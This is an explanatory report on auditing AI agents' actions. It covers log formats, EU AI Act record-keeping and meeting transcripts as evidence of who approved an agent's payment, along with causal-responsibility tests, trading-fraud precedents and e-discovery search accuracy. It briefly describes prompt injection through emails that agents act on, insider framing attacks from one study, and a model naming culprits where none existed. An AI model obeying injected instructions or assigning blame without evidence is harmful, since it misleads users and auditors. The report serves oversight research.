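| | Nian and colleagues | Ojewale and colleagues | Surapani and colleagues |
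|---|---|---|---|
| Main unit | A step in an agent's run | An event in a model's history | A tool call |
| Action | Type, input, output and time | Type, time and details | Operation, target and argument |
| Who was involved | Chain from the component that acted back to the original requester | Actor, plus the owner of each human decision | Ordered chain of people, organisations and agents |
| Permission | Approval status, as part of the context | Approval or waiver, with its scope and limits | Scope of the delegated authority |
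| Reason | No separate field | Rationale for each human decision | No separate field, but evidence of where the content came from |

The evidence about content in the last column addresses a problem specific to language models. An agent reads emails and documents as data, but they may contain instructions, and the agent may follow them using the authority of the person it works for. Surapani and colleagues therefore want to trace both who passed authority to whom and where the text that led to the action came from. Without the second trace, a log could show the agent's account as the source of an action that a stranger's email caused.

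Their review of 89 sources concludes that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a human, keep those actions within what the human delegated, and contest them afterwards. Companies have little reason to publish the details of their internal controls, so some deployments that meet these conditions may be undocumented. Still, the finding fits what Nian and colleagues report about missing approvals and hand-overs.

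Only Ojewale and colleagues' scheme has a separate field for the reason for a decision. Nian and colleagues object that it covers events such as the start of fine-tuning but not tool calls, retries or delegation between agents. The objection is fair, but the gap looks easy to close. A company could use the same kind of entry to record approvals of an agent's riskier actions, listing the approver, the exact action, its limits and the reason. For the email, "approved by the manager, summary only, no customer names" would have been enough. It is harder to get busy people to fill in the reason with something more informative than "OK".

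### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties to keep logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that emails summaries to clients normally would not.

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must include the time of each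 use, the database consulted, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 does not explicitly require logs to name any person who checked or approved anything.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put their name on it, to keep automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Some uses may call for a longer period, but where six months is enough, the log may have been lawfully deleted by the time someone complains in the seventh month.

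As of December 2026, none of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the European Parliament Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), one reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They have since published a harmonised standard on quality management but have not finished one for logs.

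### Purpose and the human decision

The five parts of the verdict don't include the purpose of an action, which often determines whether the action was reasonable. The names belonged in the email if the manager wanted the client to check a list of its own customers, but not if he wanted to show the client how other companies use the product. The agent would make the same tool calls in both cases, and the log might look identical. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so people still have to interpret it.

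People seldom state the purpose of a typed request, because they leave out what they think everyone already knows. The assistant and the manager had both been in Monday's meeting, so a request for "Monday's summary" seemed clear. An agent that had only the typed words could follow them exactly and still do something nobody in the meeting wanted.

The human decision behind the action is often just as hard to find. Ojewale and colleagues describe how records of who approved a change to an AI system end up scattered across email threads and other tools. An approval button is better, but a click proves only that someone using that account clicked. It doesn't show whether the person read the whole email or approved it while rushing through dozens of requests.

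Many of an agent's actions, such as sending email, involve no approval click because someone had already decided, perhaps weeks earlier, that the agent could take them without asking. That decision may matter more than anything that happened on the day of the action. A log that starts when the agent receives its task would not include the decision, so an investigator has to look in the agent's settings and in any record of who changed them. If two people agreed on the change in conversation, their reasons may appear only in a transcript.

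## Using recorded speech to establish who authorised an agent

How much such a transcript can settle depends on the exact rule and the exact words. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $48,000 on a Tuesday, using a purchasing clerk's account. The company's finance manager must approve every payment above $25,000, but the agent log has no approval field, so under Nian and colleagues' Proposition 1 an auditor can't decide from the log whether the payment complied. The auditor opens the transcript of Monday's meeting and finds one of these remarks:

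- "Pay the 48,000 tomorrow."
- "Get that backlog cleared before quarter end."
- "Wait until the audit is done."

No published study seems to have tested auditors on a case like this. The nearest evidence comes from simulated accidents among AI agents, proposals for controlling what agents may do, and legal cases about trading programs.

### What a transcript adds to the verdict

A transcript adds almost nothing about the action itself. The log and the bank statement already show the payee, the amount and the time, and Monday's speech was recorded before the payment was made. If the transcript shows $40,000 and the bank statement shows $48,000, the speech recogniser probably made an error.

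Meeting transcripts can't show what happened during the agent's run, but they can add a good deal of context, because people in meetings explain why a payment is urgent or why they are disputing an invoice. If a transcript showed that the supplier had threatened to stop deliveries on Wednesday, the auditor would at least understand why someone wanted the money to go out on Tuesday.

A transcript can help show compliance if it contains the missing approval and the rule allows spoken approval. If the finance manager has to approve payments inside the payment system, a clear "yes" in a meeting doesn't count. Transcripts can also reveal unwritten rules. They might show that her deputy approves large payments every August while she is away, and that she thanks him for it. That would be a good reason to be lenient with a clerk who relied on the deputy, but it wouldn't change the written rule.

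Transcripts are better evidence of compliance than of a violation. When an auditor checks whether a finance manager approved an agent's payment, one clear approval in the transcripts may be enough to show that the payment complied. If the auditor finds none, the case usually stays undecided, because the manager may have approved the payment in an unrecorded phone call.

Many companies' records are weakest on who was responsible for an agent's actions. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Strata, which sells identity software, only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, call the problem an "attribution gap": the agent's credentials are valid and every check passes, but no record links its actions to a task that a person authorised. In the example, the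 records stop at the clerk's account. The transcript could show that the clerk was passing on someone else's request, which would give the auditor a person to ask. This wouldn't close the gap, because the auditor would still have to connect that person's words to what the agent did.

Finally, someone could alter a transcript, for example by deleting the "don't" from "don't pay", so the company should digitally sign the transcript and the audio as soon as the meeting ends, as it would a log. Transcripts stored separately from the log can also help expose tampering with it. If people discussed a payment at a meeting and the log doesn't contain it, an auditor should worry that someone deleted the entry.

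### Testing the three remarks

The auditor has to find out who made the remark, whether that person had the authority to approve the payment, which payment they meant, and whether the remark reached the agent.

Suppose an auditor checking an agent's payment finds the remark "Pay the 48,000 tomorrow" in a transcript. It is strong evidence of approval if the finance manager said it, but only a request if the sales director did, so a wrong speaker label could reverse the auditor's conclusion. The amount and the day match the payment, but the speaker doesn't name a supplier, so the auditor should also check whether any other invoice was for the same sum.

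*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for letting an AI agent act inside a person's online accounts. It argues that permission should be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, with a separate confirmation for irreversible transfers of money. The recorded remark is explicit and fairly specific, but a confirmation screen would have added the payee and the bank account, which people seldom read out in meetings.

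The auditor also can't assume that the agent paid because of the remark. It may have had no information about Monday's meeting and paid because the invoice fell due on Tuesday. The finance manager would then have approved the payment, but the agent would have paid without checking. That breaks the rule only if the company requires the agent to confirm approval before paying, as well as requiring the approval itself. Either way, the company has a problem, because the agent would presumably have paid even if she hadn't approved.

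When the finance manager said "Get that backlog cleared before quarter end," she had the authority to approve payments, but it isn't clear that she was using it. She named no supplier or amount, and the backlog could be unpaid invoices, late deliveries or unanswered complaints. Even if she meant invoices, she may have wanted her staff to bring them to her for approval, or to settle the disputed ones first.

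The remark may still have caused the payment. An agent that read it in the transcript, or was given it by a clerk, could have treated it as a goal and paid everything outstanding. The finance manager would then share some responsibility for giving a careless instruction, but she would not have approved the $48,000. The company set a threshold so that someone would consider each large payment separately, and she didn't do that by expressing a general wish to clear a backlog. A long archive could weaken this conclusion if it showed that she had used the same words in earlier quarters, that staff had paid large invoices as a result, and that she had never objected.

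The finance manager's words, "Wait until the audit is done," are close to a refusal. But the auditor needs to know which audit she meant and whether it had finished by Tuesday. If it finished that morning, her condition was met, but she may have wanted to see the results before deciding. She could also have changed her mind on Monday evening, so the auditor has to search everything up to the moment of payment.

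If the remark came from a junior accountant, it doesn't affect whether the payment was approved, but it matters a great deal for responsibility, because someone heard a warning and the money still went out. Who is to blame depends partly on whether the warning reached the agent. If the agent had it in its context and paid anyway, the agent has a serious fault. If the agent never received it, the failure lies with whoever should have put a hold on the invoice.

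### Linking a remark to a payment

Auditors can match a remark to an action by time, names and amounts. If the action is a payment, the remark has to come before someone scheduled it, which could be days before the money moved. A supplier's name narrows the search, though speech recognisers often get names wrong. An unusual amount is better evidence than a round one, but "forty-eight" could also be a number of hours or boxes.

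These matches show only that a remark could have led to the payment. The agent's retrieved context, the text that the software fetched and gave to the model before it acted, is better evidence. If the log contains Monday's passage, timestamped just before the payment, the auditor knows that the remark reached the model, but the agent may have ignored it. Nian and colleagues point out that an agent's trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the connection.

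In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose that each agent sign its messages and list, at the time, the earlier messages it is acting on. They treat each citation as the sender's admission that it acted because of the cited message. Spoken remarks come with no such citations. A language model can also cite a passage that had no effect on it, so the system reruns the events without the suspected cause and checks whether the outcome changes.

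The company could give the agent Tuesday's task again without Monday's remark, and if the agent still pays, the remark wasn't necessary. This test is rarely possible with people. The rerun is exact only if the company kept the same model, settings and inputs. When another company hosts the model and its output varies, the auditor has to run the task many times with and without the remark and compare how often the agent pays.

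Removing one cause at a time can mislead when there are two. Suppose the agent had the remark and also a standing instruction to pay invoices on their due date, and either would have been enough. Removing the remark changes nothing, and neither does removing the instruction, so each looks irrelevant. Du and Chen use an established measure of responsibility that handles this case:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

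X is a minimal set of causes that would have to change to prevent the outcome, W is the set of other events that the test has to hold fixed, and |X| and |W| are their sizes. Here W is empty and X contains two causes, the remark and the instruction, so each cause scores 1/2. The scores measure involvement rather than shares of the blame, and they don't have to add up to one.

#### How false links arise

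Du and Chen show how a dishonest insider could implicate an innocent colleague in harm. The insider waits for the colleague to send a message, then issues a harmful command that cites it. If the message never comes, the insider behaves properly, so the message is a real cause of the harm. In the payment case, a clerk who wanted the supplier paid could wait for the finance manager to complain about the backlog and then quote her to the agent. Du and Chen ran attacks of this kind in 600 simulated incidents, and the victim was a full cause of the harm every time. Their system never found the victim culpable, because it also requires proof that the accused broke a duty of their own. An auditor with an archive should apply the same rule, since almost any manager has said something that a clerk could quote.

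False links also come from assuming that somebody must be to blame. Du and Chen simulated 300 accidents that had no culprit and asked a language model who was responsible. It named someone in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another set of accidents, a worker was hurt because nobody had ordered a machine to stop. The model blamed an innocent party in 67 to 100 per cent of runs unless the researchers listed the silent person as a candidate. The main model in these tests was Qwen2.5-72B, which is now old, and current models may do better. But the error is easy to make with transcripts, because they contain no passage to find when someone fails to speak. If the accounts supervisor should have put a hold on the invoice but said nothing all Monday, a search for remarks about the payment will not turn up her name.

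Hindsight makes a vague remark look more specific than it was. An auditor who knows that $48,000 left the account on Tuesday will easily read "get that backlog cleared" as the order to send it. On Monday the same words were compatible with a dozen other things, most of which never happened and so don't come to mind. One way to correct for this is to compare two probabilities:

strength of the evidence = P(remark, if she approved the payment) / P(remark, if she did not)

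Suppose, as an invented example, that the finance manager tells people to clear the backlog before nine out of ten quarter ends, whether or not she has approved a particular invoice. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the remark is no evidence that she approved it. If she would say "Pay the 48,000 tomorrow" in half the cases where she had approved such a payment, and in one in a hundred where she had not, the ratio would be 0.5 / 0.01 = 50.

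A large archive helps the auditor estimate the denominator of this fraction. The auditor can look up earlier occasions when the speaker talked about the backlog and see how often no large payment followed, which a recording of Monday's meeting alone could not show. A second opinion from someone who doesn't know about the payment would also help, as it does with unclear audio.

### What decided the trading cases

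Algorithmic trading is the closest precedent, because trading programs place orders in fractions of a second without anyone approving each one. Exchanges keep detailed data on every order, so investigators usually know what a program did, but they still have to prove what it was for.

In October 2014 the SEC (2014), the American stock-market regulator, announced its first case of market manipulation by a high-frequency trading firm. Athena Capital Research used a program it called Gravy to influence the closing prices of thousands of shares on the Nasdaq exchange. Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at the end of the day. For example, Athena would agree to sell shares in the auction, then buy heavily in the last seconds before it, pushing up its own selling price. The data showed that Athena's trades made up more than 70 per cent of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares in those seconds.

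Heavy trading at the close isn't illegal in itself, so the SEC needed evidence of what Athena knew. Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014) explains that the SEC relied on internal emails. A manager had noticed that Gravy was accumulating only about 25 per cent of its target, too little to move the price. The manager wrote to the chief technology officer and another manager: "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size." The next day the figure was 60 per cent, according to the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law.

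The link between remark and automated action is about as strong here as it gets. The email concerned a specific program and a measured shortfall, it went to a person in charge of the technology, and the same measure rose within a day. "Get that backlog cleared" has none of these features, though it may come from the right speaker. The emails were probably decisive in showing knowledge, but no court tested them, because Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

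The other case did go to trial. In 2011 Michael Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks with programs that placed a small order on one side of a commodities market and much larger orders on the other. The large orders moved the price by giving a false impression of supply or demand. Once the small order was filled, the program cancelled the large ones. A jury convicted him of fraud and of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. An appeals court upheld the conviction in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Judge Ripple, 2017).

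On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders were filled, but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. He replied that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders, and that his were real orders that anyone could have accepted. Cancelling an order is legal if the trader intended to trade when placing it, so the prosecution had to show what Coscia intended when he placed his.

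Much of that evidence came from the programs and their designer, Jeremiah Park. The programs cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, as soon as someone began to accept one, or once the small order had gone through. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that worked "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. Ripple describes the two programs as the primary evidence of intent, but adds that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing and that the jury could rely on all of it together. Law360 (2017) reported that at the oral argument he had pointed to Park's testimony as critical. It seems that the cancellation rules were the most damaging evidence and that Park's account made them hard to explain innocently.

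Neither case needed comprehensive recording. The SEC used ordinary emails, and the prosecutors used two programs and the memory of the man who had taken the instructions. In both cases, the best evidence came from the few people who told the program what to do. A company could therefore keep every instruction that people give its agents, and everything the agents retrieve, before it considers recording the whole office.

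There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on these precedents. First, they are cases that the authorities brought and won. If a trader gave his instructions aloud and the programmer kept quiet, there may never have been a case, and a transcript might have made one possible. Second, Coscia's programs followed fixed rules that an expert could explain to a jury. If an agent built on a language model pays when a manager sounds impatient, that behaviour isn't written as a rule in its code, so an auditor depends more on what people told the agent and what it read.

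A company also has to keep the evidence until it is needed. White & Case's *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm* (2014) notes that the SEC acted about five years after the trading. A company that deleted its agents' instructions after six months would no longer have had them as evidence.

### Whether an approval record would be enough

The sceptic's objection that companies should fix their logs first applies fully here, because one approval field in the log would have shown whether the payment complied.

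Recent designs do more than add a field to a log. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of one transaction. *Provable Authority* proposes a system that checks the agent's powers against the same register that sets limits for human staff, then reserves the amount and issues a single-use credential. The system also counts payments towards a total limit, which matters in the example because an agent could split $48,000 into two payments of $24,000, each below the threshold.

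Approving things this way can be quick. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a link between the workplace chat app Slack and OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for controlling what agents can reach. When an agent requests more permissions, a team member can approve or reject the request in Slack. The Slack message is then the approval record. Unlike a remark in a meeting, it answers a particular request and changes what the agent can do.

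| Question about the $48,000 | Approval record | Transcript of Monday's meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Did the finance manager approve it? | Yes, if the entry names her and this payment | Only if her words were clear and the speaker label is right |
| Did her approval reach the agent before it paid? | Yes, if the agent can't pay without it | Unknown without a log of what the agent read |
| Did anyone put pressure on her? | No information | Perhaps, if it happened in the meeting |
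| Did anyone object? | Only if the form asks | Perhaps, if someone objected aloud |
| What else does the evidence expose? | Very little | Everything else that people said |

The objection is right about compliance. A company that wants to know whether someone approved its agents' payments should build approval records, and a transcript is a poor substitute.

But a payment can have a valid approval and still be a mistake. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking transactions between agents, gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a specification, wrongly decides that a $40,000 part meets it and pays. The buyer can end up with the wrong part even if the seller is honest. An approval record would show that the finance manager accepted the payment, but not what people had told her about it. If a colleague had wrongly assured her that the goods had arrived, the transcript may be the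 only evidence of why she approved the payment.

An approval record also makes a reluctant approval look like a willing one. Suppose the managing director said in the meeting, "I don't want to hear about the audit again, just get them paid," and the finance manager approved the payment an hour later. Only her name is on the entry. She has to answer for approving it, but an auditor who checked only the record would miss that the managing director made the decision.

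Ignored warnings can disappear in the same way. While Gravy was running, Nasdaq sent an automated alert that it would report suspicious orders around the close. According to Mayer Brown, Athena's chief technology officer forwarded it to two managers with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose," and the trading continued. A formal approval of the program would hardly have included that remark. In *United States v. Smith*, a later spoofing case against former JPMorgan traders, colleagues testified about a meeting where compliance officials had warned traders to stop. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that they also described the defendants' anger when other traders accepted orders the defendants had meant to cancel. Prosecutors could prove these things without a recording because colleagues were willing to testify, but staff who still work for the managing director may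 be less willing.

A better form could capture some of this by asking the approver to list known objections and letting any member of staff put an invoice on hold, with a reason. Mayer Brown similarly advises trading firms to write down the legitimate reason for a trading pattern before a regulator asks. But people who are ignoring a warning have little reason to write it down, and the junior accountant may not dare to stop the managing director's payment.

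Transcripts are most useful for finding evidence of pressure and warnings, which approval records capture least well. This evidence is also much harder to search for than approvals. Someone looking for an approval knows the amount, the supplier and the likely speaker, but someone looking for a warning may not know who gave it, when or in what words, or whether anyone gave one at all.

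## Finding the passage that matters: evidence from e-discovery and enterprise search

Lawyers have spent decades searching other people's records for warnings and admissions, and researchers have measured how many they miss. These searches are part of e-discovery, in which the parties to a dispute preserve, search and hand over electronic records. Nearly all the evidence concerns emails and documents. People talk in fragments, and software transcribes some words incorrectly, so searches of transcripts will probably have worse results than those reported below.

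### Four measures of a search

Suppose an archive holds 1,000,000 short passages of conversation, and 50 of them are relevant to the $48,000 payment. A search finds 84 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the irrelevant passages. The auditor gets about 1,000 irrelevant passages and 42 relevant ones, and never sees the other 8 relevant ones.

| Measure | Formula | In this example |
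|---|---|---|
| Recall | relevant items found / all relevant items | 42 / 50 = 84% |
| Precision | relevant items found / all items found | 42 / 1,042 ≈ 4% |
| Prevalence | all relevant items / all items in the collection | 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.005% |
| Elusion | relevant items missed / all items discarded | 8 / 998,958 ≈ 0.0008% |

At this precision, the auditor has to read about 25 passages for every useful one. Recall determines what she can conclude when she finds nothing. She needs very high recall to report that nobody objected, because an objection could be among the 8 passages the search missed.

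Elusion can make a poor search look excellent. In this archive, a search that found nothing would have an elusion of 0.005 per cent, and its seller could truthfully claim that 99.995 per cent of the discarded passages were irrelevant. Elusion is therefore of little use to an auditor who doesn't also know the prevalence of relevant passages.

In practice nobody knows how many relevant passages there are, so reviewers estimate recall from a sample. They draw items at random from the whole collection, including what the search discarded, and an expert judges each one without knowing whether the search found it. In one 2026 study, the expert marked 73 of 1,000 documents as relevant, and the software had found 64 of them, so its estimated recall was 64/73, or about 88 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 78 to 94 per cent, because only the 73 relevant documents count towards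 the estimate.

This method fails when relevant items are very rare. A random sample of 1,000 passages from the archive has a 95 per cent chance of containing none of the 50 relevant ones. For the auditor to expect 73 relevant passages, she would need a sample of 1.46 million, more than the archive holds. She can sample more heavily where she expects to find something, such as the finance manager's meetings, but then she learns little about the rest.

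### What lawyers missed in 1985

The classic test of how much a search misses is Blair and Maron (1985), *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. It used just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that a company had gathered to defend a large lawsuit. Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case searched with IBM's software, revising their searches until the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, and they believed they had them. On the 40 requests that the researchers measured, the searches had found an average of 20 per cent.

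The true figure may be lower still, because Blair and Maron looked for missed documents only in the parts of the collection where they expected to find many, and they thought they might have found fewer than half of them. Average precision was 79 per cent, which helps explain the lawyers' confidence, since most of the documents they saw were useful and they had no way of seeing the ones the searches missed.

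The searches failed mainly because people use different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident. Critics of the people involved called it an accident, but those who might be to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark "We all know why we're here" and never named the subject. Blair and Maron followed another topic through five names over more than 40 hours of searching, and stopped only because they ran out of time. An auditor of AI agents should expect a worse version of this problem, because the people who pushed a doubtful payment through have the most reason to talk about it vaguely, and everyone in the room already knows which payment they mean.

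Searchers also lost documents by narrowing their searches. A single word could bring up over 10,000 documents, so they required several words at once. A relevant document then turns up only if the searcher thinks of every word and the document contains every word. Blair and Maron illustrate this for two words with invented probabilities:

recall = 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126

With five words and a probability of 0.7 at each of the ten steps, recall falls to about 3 per cent. This calculation assumes that the words occur independently. Words about one subject tend to occur together, so it underestimates recall, but recall does still fall as words are added.

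Modern software can connect "difficulty" with "accident", so the 20 per cent figure isn't a fair estimate for a current tool. The lawyers' misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss, because a better search engine doesn't show people what it missed either. The study that checked their results took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

Reading everything by hand is not a safe alternative. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) analysed a 2009 research contest in which people judged a small fraction of the documents and software used their judgements to classify the rest. The contest's official assessors were law students and lawyers from document-review companies. Two teams using this method did better than those assessors would have done by reading every document. According to JD Supra's *The Study That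 Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, recall was similar and the main gain was in precision, while the human assessors missed between 20 and 75 per cent of the relevant documents. One of the two teams came from Cormack's university, but courts have since accepted the general method.

### Generative AI against human reviewers

Newer tools use a language model to read each document and apply written instructions about what counts as relevant. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested one of these tools, Relativity's aiR for Review, on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter and compared its decisions with those of human reviewers. The final article, published in 2026, reports 83.9 per cent recall and 84.7 per cent precision. An earlier excerpt, marked as subject to revision, gave 89 and 85 per cent, and some accounts may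 still repeat those numbers.

The tool performed well less consistently when it had to identify the specific issue a document concerned. Auditors usually need that specificity. For example, an auditor may need the passages in which someone objected to a particular payment rather than every passage about payments.

A larger study, by the law firm Redgrave, attracted more attention. Relativity distributes it as *Putting Gen AI to the Test* and advertises a 98 per cent cut in review hours. The test used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded certain federal rules. One lawyer ran aiR. Separately, a team of 24 reviewed the documents with Relativity's older active-learning tool, which uses reviewers' decisions to choose what to show them next. An expert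 then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents.

| | Generative AI | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found, out of 73 in the sample | 64 | 47 |
| Recall | 87.7% | 64.4% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Elusion | about 1% | about 3% |
| Hours of work | 18 | 1,123 |

In *Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website, Robert Keeling of Redgrave presents this workflow as faster and more complete. Both elusion figures look small, but the team's 3 per cent means it missed more than a third of what the expert wanted.

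Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argue that the 88 and 64 per cent figures are not comparable. The AI's figure includes everything it flagged, while the older tool's includes only the documents it put forward that a junior lawyer then accepted. When both figures include only documents that junior lawyers accepted, the older tool reaches 64 per cent and the AI 59.5 per cent. When both include everything the software put forward, the older tool reaches 97.2 per cent and the AI 88 per cent. The 97.2 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because it seems to include all 34,409 documents that the tool sent to reviewers, about three quarters of the collection.

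This criticism is convincing. Most of the gap came from the junior lawyers, who rejected 34 per cent of the documents that the expert considered relevant. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a language model searches better than older software, but some reason to worry that adding human review can make the results worse. Cormack and Grossman have an interest too, since they developed a competing method. They trained it on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions and report that it roughly matched the AI.

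It is also uncertain how far anyone should trust the expert. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement between two reviewers as overlap:

overlap = items both marked relevant / items at least one marked relevant

The overlap between the expert and the junior lawyers was 0.32. Overlap this low is common between professional reviewers. When a state archivist in an earlier study judged the same records twice, the overlap between his two sets of judgments was between 0.60 and 0.81. If two auditors read the same archive for signs that somebody pressured the finance manager, they may well pick different passages.

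Neil Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that the researchers showed the expert the AI's reasons for 151 documents he had marked as irrelevant, and the expert changed ten of them to relevant. This implies that he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents. Keeling counts this as a benefit of the AI. Cameron replies that nobody checked whether the reasons were right or merely persuasive, and that the researchers never tried to talk the expert out of a document he had accepted. Cameron's worry seems more important for an audit, because a fluent explanation of why "get that backlog cleared" amounts to an approval could persuade an auditor to abandon a correct first reading of the remark.

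Cameron also describes how the human team's quality check failed. The team sampled the documents it had set aside, in the standard way, and concluded that it had found 100 per cent of the relevant documents in the collection. The check couldn't detect relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. Only the random sample of the whole collection showed that the true figure was 64 per cent.

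### Why precision from one collection does not carry over

The same Relativity product had a precision of 84.7 per cent on the 1,600 documents and 28.6 per cent on the opioid documents. The legal test in the opioid study was deliberately hard, which accounts for some of the difference. Prevalence also matters, and its effect is simple arithmetic:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

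The false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant items that the search flags. In the next table, recall stays at 84 per cent and only the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Precision with 0.1% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, a sample chosen to be rich | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 7.3%, as in the opioid study | 98.5% | 86.9% |
| 0.6% | 83.5% | 33.6% |
| 0.005%, as in the archive example | 4.0% | 0.4% |

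A supplier could test a search tool on a sample in which half the passages are relevant, report a precision above 98 per cent, and sell it to a company where 24 of every 25 flagged passages are irrelevant. The tool would work equally well in both places, but the company's archive contains a far higher proportion of irrelevant passages that it can flag by mistake.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent may be optimistic. In the opioid sample, the AI flagged roughly 160 of the 927 irrelevant documents, or 17 per cent. At that rate it would flag about 170,000 irrelevant passages in the archive. The rate would probably be much lower there, because most office conversation has nothing to do with payments, while the opioid documents all came from one company's files on related subjects. Nobody seems to have measured the rate on a real archive of workplace speech.

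Precision can be high even when prevalence is low. Cormack and Grossman point out that only 0.3 to 1.5 per cent of the 569,034 emails in the 2009 contest were relevant to each topic, yet the best methods achieved 67 to 88 per cent precision. However, the prevalence in the archive example is 60 times lower than 0.3 per cent.

An auditor with a good agent log can avoid much of the problem by narrowing the search. If the log shows who scheduled the payment and when, she can search only the conversations that the clerk and the finance manager had in the week before. Suppose these come to 2,000 passages, 10 of them relevant. The same search would now find about 8 relevant passages and 2 irrelevant ones, and she could read all 2,000 if the case were serious enough. She would miss anything that other people said, or that these two said earlier. Still, this suggests that an archive is much better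 for explaining an action already identified in the log than for searching everybody's conversations for signs of trouble, which has the lowest precision and wrongly flags the most people.

### How enterprise search answers a question

Few companies would pay for a legal review every time an agent did something odd. An auditor is more likely to type a question into enterprise search, which covers the company's messages, files and transcripts.

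The index lists which words each passage contains. Many systems also convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings near one another. When someone asks a question, the software filters out items they don't have permission to open. It ranks the rest and passes the best few, often ten, to a language model, which writes an answer from them. In newer designs, an agent can repeat the search. *AgenticRAG* (2026) describes an agent that searches the whole collection, then looks for a pattern inside a promising file, and opens the file if the extracts aren't enough.

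A failure at any of these steps can produce the same fluent answer. If the clerk doesn't have permission to open Monday's transcript, the software may report that it found no approval, and she can't tell whether no approval exists or the filter excluded the transcript.

Permissions can also be too broad. If someone saves a transcript in a folder that the whole company can open, hardly anyone will come across it by browsing, but a search tool will show it to any employee who asks a relevant question. This concern is reasonable, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often it happens. The benchmarks below test only whether a system finds the answer, not whether the person asking should see it.

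All three benchmarks use invented companies, because real archives are confidential. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a company with 530 employees and 39,190 items, including 321 meeting transcripts and 33,632 chat messages. Many questions, such as which features people had discussed but never built, required several sources. The best agent scored 33 out of 100. Searching was the main weakness. One model scored 77 when it was given all the material about the product in question, but only 42 when it had to search the same material itself.

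Those models are now old. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) used a newer one and a much larger collection of about 500,000 items, including 10,000 meeting transcripts. Plain keyword search did best overall, finding 68 per cent of the necessary documents and leading to a correct answer 69 per cent of the time. Search by meaning found only 46 per cent of the necessary documents. It did worse than keyword search even on questions deliberately worded differently from the documents, perhaps because the embedding model was trained mostly on public text and so hadn't been exposed to the company's project names and jargon.

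The hardest questions in that benchmark required finding every relevant document. Keyword search found 47 per cent of them, and an agent that explored the files step by step found 59 per cent. An auditor who wants to know whether anybody objected is asking this kind of question. Recall also fell as the collection grew from 5,000 items to the full half million, as Blair and Maron had predicted, so a company that records more will find each passage harder to retrieve. Sun and colleagues add that their invented conversations stay on topic more than real ones, which could make real transcripts either easier or harder to search.

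*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can cope with records that change. In its simulated workplace, people correct figures and move deadlines, and the old versions stay in the archive. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better when it received more records. It answered 53 per cent of 1,613 questions correctly with 10 records, 68 per cent with 50, and 76 per cent with 100. Even with 100 records, the search had found only about 65 per cent of the evidence.

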